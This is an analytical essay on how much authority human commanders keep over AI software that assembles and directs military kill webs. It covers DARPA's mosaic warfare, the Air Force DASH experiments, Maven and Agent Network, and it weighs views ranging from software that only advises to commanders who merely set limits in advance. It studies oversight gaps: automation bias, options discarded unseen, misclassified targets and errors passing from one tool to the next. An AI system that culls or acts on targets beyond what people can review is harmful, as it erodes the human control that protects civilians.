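# Human authority over software that assembles and directs kill webs

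## How a kill web works and where its software makes choices

A kill web is a military network that can join many sensors, command posts and weapons into many alternative paths from finding a target to striking it. The United States has worked on such networks since at least 2019, and other countries are working on them too. *The BattleWeb*, a paper from the British Army's think tank, describes a design in which any sensor can activate any weapon in near-real time. Orchestration software at the centre picks the sensors, links and weapons for each strike and allocates fire among the targets. Its developers present it as an aid to commanders, but whether it remains only an aid is disputed. Much of the dispute concerns what the software does before a commander sees anything.

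### From chain to web

A kill chain is the sequence of steps in striking a target. American doctrine usually lists six: find the target, fix its position, track it, choose a weapon and obtain approval, engage, and assess the damage. *Mission (Command) Complete* (McGiffin, 2024), an article in the US military's *Joint Force Quarterly*, instead divides the chain into five jobs, all of them necessary. A sensor collects information, a communicator relays it, a processor analyses it, a decider picks a course of action, and an effector (usually a weapon) carries it out.

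McGiffin's example is a tank, which contains a complete kill chain. The optics find the enemy, the crew talk to one another, the gunner and a targeting computer work out the shot, the vehicle commander decides to engage, and the main gun fires. This makes it easy to know who decided what, but the tank that spots the enemy also has to shoot, however badly placed it is. Sharing the work between vehicles or services has been slow because each service bought its own radios and data formats. McGiffin mentions U-2 spy planes that carry special communications equipment just so that two types of American fighter can exchange data.

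A kill web breaks the kill chain into parts that any force can use. A satellite might find a missile launcher, an Army command post might refine its position, and a Navy ship might fire. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, took this further with mosaic warfare, which combines many small, separable units as needed instead of relying on a few expensive platforms that do everything.

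DARPA's *ACK*, the agency's page on its Adapting Cross-Domain Kill-Webs programme, explains why people struggle to combine forces from different domains. Commanders have little or no view of what forces in other domains could offer them, cannot easily weigh a new mission against the one a borrowed unit is already doing, and have no quick way to compare the resulting options. Operators were still checking availability and coordinating sensors by hand when DARPA hired the contractor BAE Systems to work on the problem, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems selected by DARPA to create autonomy software* (2019).

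### Ten targets, three plans

In a hypothetical case, a commander has six sensors, five command nodes and eight weapons to use against ten targets, and each weapon can fire once. A chain needs one sensor to track the target, one node to process and relay the data, and one weapon. So each target has 6 × 5 × 8 = 240 possible chains, and the ten together have 2,400.

There are far more complete plans, since each one assigns every weapon. Suppose that each weapon goes to a different target and that sensors and nodes can serve several shots at once. Eight weapons can then be assigned to ten targets in 10!/2! = 1,814,400 ways. Each of the eight shots can use any of 30 pairings of sensor and node, which multiplies the total by 30⁸. This gives about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ possible plans, of which the commander sees three.

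The figure of 240 is realistic. Since 2025 the US Air Force has run experiments in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), in which software teams build tools for crews fighting a simulated battle. In the second experiment, two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). That is about 300 solutions per problem, and each problem only required matching a weapon to a target.

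### What the software does, in order

DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* describes an Air Force model that divides command and control into 52 functions, each a specific choice that a person makes. Thirteen belong to battle management, which means deciding during a fight which forces do what, against which targets and when. Colonel Jonathan Zall, who developed the model, says in Brown's *Air Force plans to add ‘science’ to the ‘art’ of war* that developers can use it to find where machines "can take on decision-making roles", which leaves people the decisions that need moral judgment.

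Orchestration software begins by fusing tracks. For ten targets, the commander's six sensors might report perhaps thirty detections, some of them the same vehicle seen twice. The software decides which detections belong together, as surveillance operators used to do at their scopes. If it merges two vehicles by mistake, they appear as a single target.

The software then classifies and ranks each object. Intelligence analysts used to identify objects, and a targeting staff ranked them by the commander's priorities. Much of this work falls under one of the Air Force's 13 functions, "perceive actionable entity", which DefenseScoop describes as determining whether an object of interest should become a target. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) defines the function more broadly, as determining which actions against an entity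 are possible, permissible and desirable, including rescue or resupply. Commanders and their lawyers judge what is permissible. The tools in the first DASH experiment had to respect rules of engagement, so someone had to turn those rules into constraints that a program can apply.

Next, the software has to find out which sensors and weapons are free. DARPA borrowed its method from e-commerce. Units with something to offer act as suppliers in a marketplace, units in need act as consumers, and software matches bids to offers. C4ISRNET's *A weapon system raises its hand if available under DARPA program* (2020) reported that Tim Grayson, who directed the DARPA office in charge, said the tool would look for a "good enough" capability. In matching bids to offers, the software also chooses whose mission gives way. If a drone stops watching a road in order to follow target 4, the troops on that road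 lose their cover, and the value the software assigns to that loss determines whether the trade goes through. Officers used to negotiate such trades by phone or through liaison officers. DARPA calls the software that stands in for a supplier a "Virtual Liaison".

The software then builds candidate chains from these parts. The Air Force calls the function for the weapon end of the chain "match effectors". A solicitation on BidNet Direct defines it as working out which units or weapons "potentially can and may" achieve an effect, and then ranking them. Battle managers have done this slowly, from training and memory. In the second DASH experiment, people took about 16 minutes to produce three options, while the software took about eight seconds to produce ten, according to a Space Force general cited in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*.

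The software then eliminates most of the candidate chains. Suppose that only four of the six sensors can see target 4, three of the five nodes have a working link, and three of the eight weapons are in range. That leaves 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 workable chains out of 240. Because 36 is still too many to show, the software scores them, adding points for arriving quickly and deducting points for risk to aircraft, use of a scarce missile and, if the designers included it, expected harm to civilians. Changing the weights given to these factors can change which plan ranks first. Staff officers used to narrow the options themselves, using weights they kept in their heads, which had its own problems. Now engineers and whoever supplies the data determine much of this in advance.

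The evidence on how well the software weeds out bad options is mixed and comes almost entirely from the Air Force. The general who praised the tools' speed also said that their options "weren't necessarily completely viable", and gave the example of a weapon with an infrared seeker proposed for use in cloudy weather. The Department of War put the software's accuracy on a par with that of human crews, and mentioned one tool whose recommendations were valid 70 percent of the time before a proposed fix, a rate at which 90 of 300 options would be invalid.

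The third experiment produced much better results. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable, against 48 percent for people, who took around 19 minutes. The comparison somewhat overstates the tool's advantage. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, told Breaking Defense (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, 2026) that the scenario deliberately pushed the crews outside their normal training and that they worked with unclassified stand-ins for the data they knew. The company behind the winning tool had also cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written briefings for it beforehand, so the 97 percent partly reflects human work on the data. Weather, which had caused problems for the earlier tools, was mostly absent from the simulation, and organisers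 fed it in by hand.

The plans that remain after filtering appear on a screen. Ohlund compares this step to the work of a good staff officer, who packages the options for the general. He wants computers to do that work and present the "highest quality menu of decisions", he said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). Somebody still has to choose how many plans to show and how much they should differ, because the three highest-scoring plans could easily be identical except for the relay aircraft. The software can also present only one option. In a live air defence demonstration in 2020, DARPA's software analysed thousands of options and then recommended one set of assets and one "play" to the commander, according to DARPA's *Creating Cross-Domain Kill Webs in Real Time* (2020).

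Once a play is approved, the orders go out. In that demonstration, the software sent the selected play to a fire control system and an incident management program. Automated messages over Link 16, a military data link, then scrambled fighters and cued the interception of cruise missiles. This step involves choosing who receives which order and when. Controllers used to make that choice as they read orders out by radio, and they could ask about an order that seemed odd.

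The last function is to reassign when something fails. DARPA counts rapid substitution among the main benefits of a kill web, and it is surely a military advantage. But if the commander approves a plan, weapon 3 breaks down, and the software replaces it with weapon 6, which has a larger warhead and a different approach route, it is unclear whether she approved that strike. A battle manager would once have chosen the substitute and asked her if the change was big enough. Software needs a rule for which changes are big enough to ask her about, and someone has to write that rule before the battle.

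The early DASH experiments tested such functions one at a time. In May 2026 the Air Force joined three of them in a single workflow that identifies what matters, matches forces to it and generates courses of action. Different companies supplied the tools, and a program from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them. One air battle manager told DefenseScoop that a week earlier his team had needed up to an hour for a single tasking, and that it could now do five or six in that time. Speed figures don't measure how errors carry through the workflow. Each tool takes the previous tool's output as its input, so if the first tool labels an ambulance as a launcher, the second treats it as a launcher and looks for a weapon to use against it.

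Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools in the third DASH was ready for operational use, and generating courses of action is only one of the 13 battle management functions. But ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* reports that organisers built the framework so that proven tools can move onto classified networks. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a project to connect AI agents with commanders. *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the agents will scan intelligence continuously and turn it into decision options within seconds. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*, officials promise that human judgment will stay at the centre of every targeting decision.

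### Before the screen lights up

By the time the commander reads her three plans, the software has already treated ten objects as targets. If target 7 is a farm truck, all three plans may include a strike on it, in which case choosing carefully among them will not save the driver. With eight weapons for ten targets, every plan also leaves two alone. The software may have ranked targets 9 and 10 last because they were not moving, though one of them could be a launcher preparing to fire. Other options may never have reached her screen. A plan with a smaller warhead that arrived four minutes later might have ranked fourth, and "keep watching for ten minutes" might not have been a plan at all if nobody had set up the software to count waiting as an option.

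Commanders have never seen every option. A tired staff that offers three plans has also discarded others, probably less consistently than a program would. But a commander can ask a staff officer what he left out and why. She can do the same with software only if its designers made it record the discarded plans and gave her a way to look through them. Nothing in the technology prevents designers from doing this.

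### In the loop, and in control

Three terms are commonly used to describe human involvement. A person is in the loop if the system cannot take an action until she approves it. She is on the loop if the system will act unless she vetoes the action. She is out of the loop if she has no part in the system's actions once it is running. In the example, the commander is in the loop if the three plans wait for her to pick one, and on the loop if the top plan starts automatically when she doesn't respond within thirty seconds. She is out of the loop if she switched the system on that morning and it works through targets without her as they appear.

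The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" are useful, but they usually describe only the release of force. A commander can be in the loop for the strike but out of it for the classification, ranking and culling. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, raises the same difficulty because it distinguishes between weapons by who selects the target. Writers also use the terms loosely. In *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, Simonetti and Tripodi (2020) expect military decisions to keep requiring a human "on the loop", but the role they describe involves judgment and professional experience, which is much more than a veto.

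Legal authority, practical control, and understanding are three different things. Legal authority is the right to give or refuse the order. The Pentagon's dictionary, which Simonetti and Tripodi quote, defines command and control as the exercise of "authority and direction" by a properly designated commander, and no software changes who that is. Practical control is the ability to change what happens, such as by removing a target from the list, asking for a different weapon, or stopping an attack already under way. Understanding means knowing enough about a plan to judge it, including what the targets are, how certain their identification is, and what the alternatives were.

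The commander in the example plainly has authority. She may refuse all three plans, and only a superior can overrule her. She has less control than she appears to have. If she refuses, she cannot assemble a fourth plan by hand from 10¹⁸ possibilities, so she may have to choose between the plans offered and no attack, perhaps with missiles on the way. Her understanding may be weaker still. The three plans contain 24 chains in total, and people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking (automation bias). Some information is also withheld from her by design. DARPA wants suppliers in its marketplace to offer effects without revealing how they will achieve them. This protects secret capabilities, but it also means that a commander may approve a chain with a link she is not allowed to examine. Zall describes the Air Force's tools as working "behind the glass, mostly transparent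 to them", apparently meaning that operators will not notice them.

A person can also have one of the three without another. An analyst may understand that target 7 is a farm truck but have no authority to remove it. An operator with an abort button has some control over a strike even if she does not understand it at all.

There are four competing views on where human authority should lie. The first is that software should advise and commanders should decide. The second is that commanders should set limits and software should allocate within them. The third is that the speed of battle will require people either to supervise the software or to leave the decisions to it. The fourth is that human control must cover the software's recommendations as well as the final order. These views differ on five questions: when a decision aid becomes an autonomous weapon, whether approving a machine's plan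 is a real decision, how much time a fast battle leaves for people to decide, whether anyone can still make the judgments that the law requires, and who is responsible for errors.

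## The view that software advises and commanders decide

The Pentagon says publicly that its software advises and its commanders decide. The Department of War announced Agent Network on 25 June 2026 in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. It promised that the system "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders stay in charge of every decision. The same day, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg, in a story that NDTV republished, that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, wrote in March, during the war with Iran, that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot, what not to shoot and when (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco 2026, *Beyond Targeting*).

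In the strongest version of this view, a program can find the target, pick the missile and draft the order and still only be advising, provided that no weapon fires until a person with the authority to refuse has decided to fire it.

These statements describe the Pentagon's current tools and don't bind it for the future. The joint targeting doctrine it revised in April describes future AI that initiates actions while humans monitor. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the Pentagon also sought looser terms this year in contract talks with Anthropic, whose Claude models have powered Maven's language tools. It asked Anthropic to drop terms restricting the models' use in fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic refused. None of this makes the June statements false, but anyone relying on them should know that they could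 become outdated.

### Maven and the agents

The Maven Smart System, a map-based program that Palantir develops for the Pentagon, is the most widespread system the promise covers. Every US combatant command was using it by March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that it had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September. The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026).

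Maven puts many feeds on one screen. At US Central Command it drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS. Computer-vision models search drone and satellite images for possible targets, and a yellow box appears around each one they find.

Suppose the box surrounds target 7, the farm truck from the earlier example, and an analyst believes it is a launcher. The analyst nominates it with three mouse clicks, which puts it on a target board with separate columns for planned targets, urgent targets and strikes already under way. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, demonstrated these steps in March 2026, and Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI* provides a transcript and summary.

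Maven then ranks the aircraft or launchers that could hit the truck, using criteria such as time to target, fuel and the right munitions. Users can apparently adjust these criteria, which supports the Pentagon's position, since a commander who would rather wait for a smaller bomb can set the software to favour one. Expected harm to civilians wasn't among the criteria in the demonstration, although CSIS notes that Maven shows information about civilian populations in the same interface. The user picks an option, orders the strike and watches the result on a surveillance feed.

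Stanley did not mention an approval stage, but *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes a workflow that carries each strike request up the chain of command. So people have to nominate the target, choose the weapon and approve the strike before an order goes out, and any of them can stop it. It isn't publicly known whether Maven requires any of them to look at the underlying evidence first, such as the images behind the yellow box.

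After the approval, software can take over again. In a 2020 exercise in North Carolina, a program picked out a decommissioned tank and prompted soldiers to confirm it. After they did, the system itself sent a message to a rocket launcher, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024).

Agent Network would add AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user with little step-by-step instruction. The companies Palantir and Lumbra are working on it with the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. On its website, the Department of War gives the scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". According to MeriTalk, officials said Agent Network's first uses would be military decision-making and "predictive targeting". They also spoke of keeping humans in supervisory roles, which sounds weaker than commanders deciding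 everything, because a supervisor can let a hundred recommendations through and step in on one.

The department called its June announcement a launch but described most of the system in the future tense. The Potomac Officers Club (2026), a trade group, still used the future tense later that summer. It is unclear whether any commander has used Agent Network in an operation.

### Why advice might leave commanders in charge

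The argument for this view is that software filters a commander's options, as staffs always have. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American cell that handled urgent targets had more than 2,000 people, according to Probasco. No commander could have seen more than a fraction of what they looked at, yet nobody concluded that the staff had taken command. Probasco reports that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which helped develop Maven, later matched that cell's performance in exercises with about 20 people. An exercise is easier than a war, so the comparison probably overstates the software's performance. Still, if 2,000 people could discard options without taking over the commander's job, it is hard to see why software and 20 people couldn't.

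Large staffs also make terrible mistakes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. So critics can't fairly compare the software with a staff that catches every error.

The view also holds that authority lies in the power to refuse. A general who signs a major's plan has still given the order, because she could have sent it back. Software doesn't remove that power. It may even make refusing easier, since a program can produce another plan in seconds and the commander needn't worry that a subordinate will resent the request.

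I think this view is right about authority, but it proves less than the Pentagon needs. Someone who draws up the shortlist for a job has a lot of influence over who gets it, even if he has no vote. A commander can refuse only the plans that reach her, and her power to refuse helps only if she can tell a bad plan from a good one.

The law also places its duties on people, not tools, and the revised targeting doctrine does the same. According to NDTV, it makes commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of strikes in their area and for obeying the law of war, whatever automated tools they use. This rule is valuable because it keeps commanders from blaming the computer. But it can't show that a commander understood what she approved, since people can be responsible for things they were unaware of, as a ship's captain is when his ship runs aground while he is asleep.

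The last step in the argument is that better information leads to better judgment. CSIS reports that Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, told an interviewer that people used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. If software gathers the data, the staff has far more time to think. The US Army War College article *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* offers a framework for using AI to distil data so that commanders can decide more clearly.

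A headquarters could use the time that software saves to think or to carry out more strikes, so which it does is an empirical question. One of the few checks on what happened in practice comes from Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that the early use of AI there reduced civilian harm.

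Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026), a newsletter, reports that Airwars documented 64 strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before Maven, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after. That is about 0.4 deaths per strike before and 0.5 after. The figures can't show that Maven caused the increase, since the United States also loosened its targeting rules and let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes in the same period. They also concern a much older version of the software. Still, they don't support the claim that better information has already protected civilians.

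### How far software resembles a staff

Much of the argument depends on comparing software to a commander's staff, and the comparison is weakest when the commander wants to question the advice. Suppose she asks a major why a farm truck is on the target list. He says it parked beside a launcher on Tuesday, and when she asks who saw it, he admits it was seen in one drone pass at dusk. With software, she can trace the claim to the drone pass if the designers kept a link to the image. But the major might also have told her before she asked that he had doubts about this target, while a program flags only the kinds of doubt that somebody built it to flag.

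A commander can ask a staff officer what he left out of a briefing. At US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, a tool inside Maven now summarises the previous 24 hours for the commander in about 15 seconds, work that used to take four or five people hours, according to an official quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026). Nobody has independently checked the figure. If it is roughly right, the tool has saved a lot of tedious work, but the command no longer has four or five people who have read the raw material and could say what is missing from the summary.

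The same thing happens on a larger scale when 20 people replace 2,000. Most of the 2,000 were probably moving data between systems and could not have objected to a target, but some could have.

Discipline is harder to reproduce in software. A staff officer can lose his career for hiding an option or presenting a guess as fact, and knowing this makes him more careful. Army Cyber Command has still tried to treat AI agents as junior staff. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said that each agent starts with limited permissions, "just like a human operator", according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*. People check the agents' work daily, retrain them where necessary and gradually give them more autonomy, as MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports.

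This is a sensible way to bring in an agent, but the programme is for defending and attacking computer networks, and all the agents' work there still has a human in the loop. The approach may not carry over to targeting in a fast war. Daily checks also need people to do them. A Pentagon intelligence security official who doesn't work on Agent Network told Defense One that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, 2026). The outlet added that governing them all will be nearly impossible.

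Defenders of the software reasonably reply that a program is much easier to inspect than a staff. Software can log every detection, ranking and click, while a major on the staff has often forgotten by the next morning why he dropped an option. If an inquiry asks him a year later, he may sincerely remember better reasons than the ones he had. Testers can also run a program through the same thousand cases after every update, including cases with ambushes, bad weather and school buses, which they can't do with a major.

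Software corrections also spread faster. Probasco recounts that soldiers noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed, and that they and the developers quickly improved it. Every user can then have the better version, whereas a lesson that one staff learns may never reach another. Errors spread the same way, so a bad update could mislead a hundred headquarters at once. The improvement also depended on soldiers who knew enough to notice the problem.

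I find the reply convincing on logs and tests, but less so on explanations. A language model can write a fluent reason for almost any ranking, and that reason may have little to do with how the software produced the ranking. People rationalise too, but a commander who has worked with a major for two years has some idea of when the major is bluffing.

*The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, published in War on the Rocks, objects that most earlier technologies only fed information into a human decision, while AI reaches the verdict itself, faster than anyone can question it. It proposes redesigning oversight and using AI to strengthen it. That is compatible with the Pentagon's view, provided that the redesign happens before the software is in wide use.

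### Findings that would refute the view

The view is about what happens in headquarters, so evidence could show it to be wrong. The strongest evidence against it would be that commanders routinely approve strikes without reviewing them. A few such cases wouldn't be enough, since people also sign staff papers without reading them.

A high approval rate wouldn't be enough either. Suppose software proposes 200 strikes and 10 of them are mistakes. One commander studies every proposal and refuses exactly those 10. Another has no time to look and refuses 10 at random, which catches half a mistake on average. Both approve 95 percent of the proposals. To tell them apart, testers could plant known errors in an exercise and count how many each commander catches. They could also check the logs to see how long each commander spent on each proposal and whether they opened the images.

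Evidence that the software withholds options in ways a commander can't detect would be just as damaging to this view. Testers could save every candidate plan for a sample of decisions and later let experienced officers choose from the full list. If the officers often preferred a plan that the original commander was never shown and had no way of finding, then the software was making part of the decision.

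Cooper's promise looks weakest where it covers the decision about what not to shoot. If a vision model misses a launcher, no yellow box appears, and nobody may decide anything about it. Conversely, Banner and Backbone reports that at Barisha, Syria, in 2019, Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had overlooked, and the commander on the ground had it attacked. Without Maven, he might never have had to make a decision about that vehicle.

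The Pentagon could run these tests more easily than anyone else, because nominations, rankings and approvals now pass through one system. In June the Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" for Agent Network, but it did not commit to measuring how carefully commanders review what the agents propose.

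## The view that commanders set limits and software allocates within them

Testing how carefully commanders review plans makes sense if approval is the decision that matters. A second view holds that the decision that matters comes before the fight, when the commander gives the software a task and limits, such as an area, a time window and the kinds of target it may strike. The software then allocates sensors and weapons within those limits. The commander may never see an individual strike, but supporters of this view would still attribute it to her, because she decided in advance which strikes were possible.

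This view is attractive because a commander can rule out every plan that puts a missile north of the river without having to choose among 10¹⁸ plans, which nobody can do well.

### Human command with machine control

*Mosaic Warfare* (Clark, Patt and Schramm, 2020) is the fullest early statement of the view, which it calls "human command and machine control". The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, published the report with DARPA's sponsorship. Patt had been deputy director of DARPA's Strategic Technologies Office, so the case comes from people close to the idea.

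In a war with China or Russia, jamming would cut senior commanders off from many of their forces, leaving junior officers to run parts of the battle without a planning staff. Clark and colleagues expect that these officers could make poor decisions or fall back on textbook tactics, which an enemy can predict. Their scheme therefore uses software to do the planning staff's work.

The commander first works out her overall approach, following the intent of her own superiors. She enters the tasks she wants done and an estimate of the enemy's size and effectiveness. The software lists the units she can still reach, and she picks the ones it may use. Those units bid for the tasks, as in DARPA's marketplace. The software simulates different combinations of units and proposes one or more courses of action, each with its units, tactics and movements. She checks these against her strategy. If none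 suits her, she changes the tasks and runs the software again.

Once the commander has chosen, her staff send out the orders at first, and in later versions the software does. Units that lose contact carry on, using their own sensors and predictions of what the other units are doing. They report when they finish, when the task becomes impossible, or when something happens that she asked to hear about, such as the arrival of an unexpected enemy force.

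Until a plan is chosen, this arrangement is hard to tell apart from software that advises. The difference is in how the scheme may develop. Clark and colleagues expect commanders to scrutinise the recommendations at first and perhaps to accept them more readily as the software builds up a track record. The software could also move from supporting decisions to managing their execution. As that happens, the commander's authority rests increasingly on what she entered at the start. The report does not go as far as proposing software that decides which tasks to do, writes its own orders and approves its own plan.

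### Three wargames

The think tank tried the scheme in three wargames set around 2035. In the first, an American task force carried out an evacuation from the Democratic Republic of Congo and helped its government resist an overthrow. The second was against a regional power attacking its neighbours, and the third, the hardest, was against a complex of radars, missiles and air defences in Tanzania and Kenya. A Traditional team played each game with the forces the Pentagon planned to have and a planning process like today's. A Mosaic team had forces of roughly equal strength, many of them in smaller units, and a mock-up of the control software.

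The Mosaic team's planners typed in what they wanted done, where, when, in what order of priority and at what risk. The mock-up returned three courses of action. Planners who disliked all three couldn't assemble a fourth by hand and had to change their inputs and run the software again. The report considers this an advantage because people who build their own plans may slip back into predictable habits. Since the planners controlled the plans almost entirely through their inputs, the games are an unusually direct test of the view.

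The Mosaic team planned faster and ran more operations at once. In the third game it reached its objectives after two of the three phases, while the Traditional team never reached them. The Mosaic team lost more units, but most were small or uncrewed, and together they cost less than a third as much as the units the Traditional team lost. The Traditional team took so long over its fifth turn that it had no time to plan a sixth.

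The games favored the Mosaic team, which had more people, and everyone assumed that the software, communications and supply lines would work. The enemy followed a script, so the games couldn't show whether a more complicated American force would confuse a real opponent, which is a main aim of mosaic warfare. Clark and colleagues acknowledge all of this.

Players tended to accept the software's force packages and tactics "without significant question or analysis". The report attributes this to the mock-up being so simple that there was little to analyse. Players did question some of the stranger plans and asked for explanations that the mock-up couldn't give. They also relied on a single score to compare the three options, although it was not a true measure of what the force could do. The report treats the quick acceptance as a sign that commanders can learn to trust such software, but it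 could equally be a sign that they would stop checking it.

The third game also produced a finding that supports the other side. The Traditional team had no control software, but it narrowed the gap in simultaneous operations when returning players assumed that the crewed units under them would work out their own tactics. This let the team think about the overall plan until losses mounted and it had to go back to the details. Some of the Mosaic team's speed may therefore have come from delegating, which commanders can also do with people.

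### Limits for the ten targets

The wargame orders had no limit on harm to civilians, and a commander in a real war would want one. For the ten targets in the earlier example, her limits might look like this.

| Limit | What the commander sets | What the software may still choose |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Strikes only between the river and the coast road | Which targets in that area to hit, and in what order |
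| Time window | 04:00 to 06:00 | The minute of each strike, and so who is on the road at the time |
| Target classes | Missile launchers and radars | Whether a given object counts as a launcher |
| Weapon types | No large warheads | Which of the smaller weapons to use, and from which direction |
| Civilian harm | No strike expected to kill more than two civilians | How to spread the expected harm across strikes |
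| Return to a person | Identification less than 90 percent certain, or a switch to a different type of weapon | Everything that doesn't meet these conditions |

Suppose the limits on area and target class leave seven of the ten targets, and the ban on large warheads leaves six of the eight weapons. If each weapon again goes to a different target, there are 7!/1! = 5,040 ways to assign them. Each of the six shots can still use any of 30 pairings of sensor and node, which multiplies the total by 30⁶. The software still has about 3.7 trillion plans to choose from, even though the limits have removed all but one in every 324,000.

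If the limits hold, none of the four trillion plans sends a weapon across the river or uses a large warhead, and the commander achieved this with a few lines of text. But she hasn't decided which launcher to leave alone, or whether to hit the one beside the clinic first or last.

The commander allowed only launchers and radars as targets, but Target 7, the farm truck, passes because the software has classed it as a launcher. The ceiling on civilian deaths probably won't protect the driver either, because software that mistakes his truck for a launcher may well count him as its crew. Both limits depend on categories and estimates that the software itself supplies.

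The last row of the table gives the most protection against this kind of mistake, but only when the software has doubts. The software refers the decision about the truck to the commander at 85 percent certainty but not at 96 percent, so a confident mistake would still endanger the driver. The same row also covers substitutions, such as using weapon 6 when weapon 3 is broken. On this view, the commander should write the rule for when the software must ask her, rather than leave it to an engineer two years earlier. If she makes too many such rules, however, she will end up approving everything again.

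A system that worked this way would probably count as an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09, because no operator selects the individual targets. Whether limits set in advance can satisfy the law of war is a separate question.

### Weights and checkpoints

Elise Annett and James Giordano, researchers at the US National Defense University, have proposed a way of writing a commander's intent into software, called Synthesized Command and Control. Its two versions differ on how often a person should step in.

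The two-part essay *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes how growing autonomy erodes human decision-making, then proposes a remedy. The second part sorts military AI into five levels, from software that gathers data to systems that direct themselves in complex environments. At the fourth level, which is close to the view discussed here, software selects and carries out actions within a defined mission, and people exercise authority "upstream", when they design and authorise the software. Annett and Giordano are wary of this arrangement, warning that people will defer to a system that seems reliable and that responsibility will spread across everyone involved. Their remedy therefore includes mandatory human checkpoints when a situation crosses set thresholds, and decision logs that others can audit.

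*Synthesized Command & Control*, a Breaking Defense opinion piece by the same two researchers, proposes relying much more on the software and doesn't mention the checkpoints. It argues that a human who approves only the final strike acts too late, because algorithms have already positioned forces and ranked targets, and that approving every earlier step would lose the speed that makes AI useful. It concludes that the commander's intent should go into the software beforehand, as constraints and weights that shape every step.

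The researchers borrow their mathematics from signal processing and treat the system's activity as a spectrum, A(f). Low frequencies represent things that change slowly, such as policy and the commander's intent, and high frequencies represent quick reactions to local events. A weighting function, W(f), sets how strongly each frequency affects the system, and applying it to A(f) gives S(f), the system's resulting behavior. In the ten-target case, "keep the port open this week" would be a low-frequency aim, and dropping target 4 to chase target 9, which has just started moving, would be a high-frequency reaction. A commander who wanted the software to stick to the plan could reduce the weight on high frequencies.

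This captures the idea that freedom comes in degrees, but it is far from a design. The piece gives no method for measuring the frequency of a decision, and it defines S(f) as the system's behaviour in the text but as supervisory constraints in a caption. The worst errors are also not always fast, since a misidentified truck can stay on the target list all day.

Weights also protect civilians less than limits do. Suppose the software awards 40 points for destroying a launcher before it fires and deducts 10 for each expected civilian death. A strike on the launcher that is expected to kill three civilians scores 10 points, which beats doing nothing, so it goes ahead. A limit of two expected deaths would rule it out whatever it scored. The software still needs weights to choose among the plans that the limits allow, so somebody has to decide how many expected civilian deaths destroying a launcher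 is worth. A commander could decide this herself, though putting a number on it is uncomfortable.

### Software as a subordinate

The best argument for this view is that armies already command people this way. Under mission command, a superior explains what she wants and why, and her subordinates decide how to do it. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* describes mission command as a leadership style based on decentralisation and subordinate initiative. It goes back to the Prussian army, and NATO has adopted it as its general philosophy of command.

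A captain ordered to hold a bridge so that a division can cross at dawn might find the bridge destroyed, a usable ford a mile upstream, and his radio dead. Because he knows what the bridge was for, he can hold the ford without new orders. His colonel doesn't give up her authority by trusting him with that decision, and supporters of this view ask why she would give it up by trusting software within similar limits. An article in War on the Rocks likewise combines mosaic forces and AI-aided command with mission command, noting that the Marines already assemble forces to suit each mission and that only the speed and complexity are new.

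Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, take the analogy furthest. They want to replace "meaningful human control", a popular standard in debates about autonomous weapons, with "meaningful human command". They define meaningful human control as direct oversight of a system, with the ability to intervene, and they argue that it requires radio links an enemy can jam and cancels out the benefits of autonomy. Under meaningful human command, the commander states the purpose, the bounds and the acceptable risk, and the machine works out the rest. It may split up its mission and delegate the parts to other machines.

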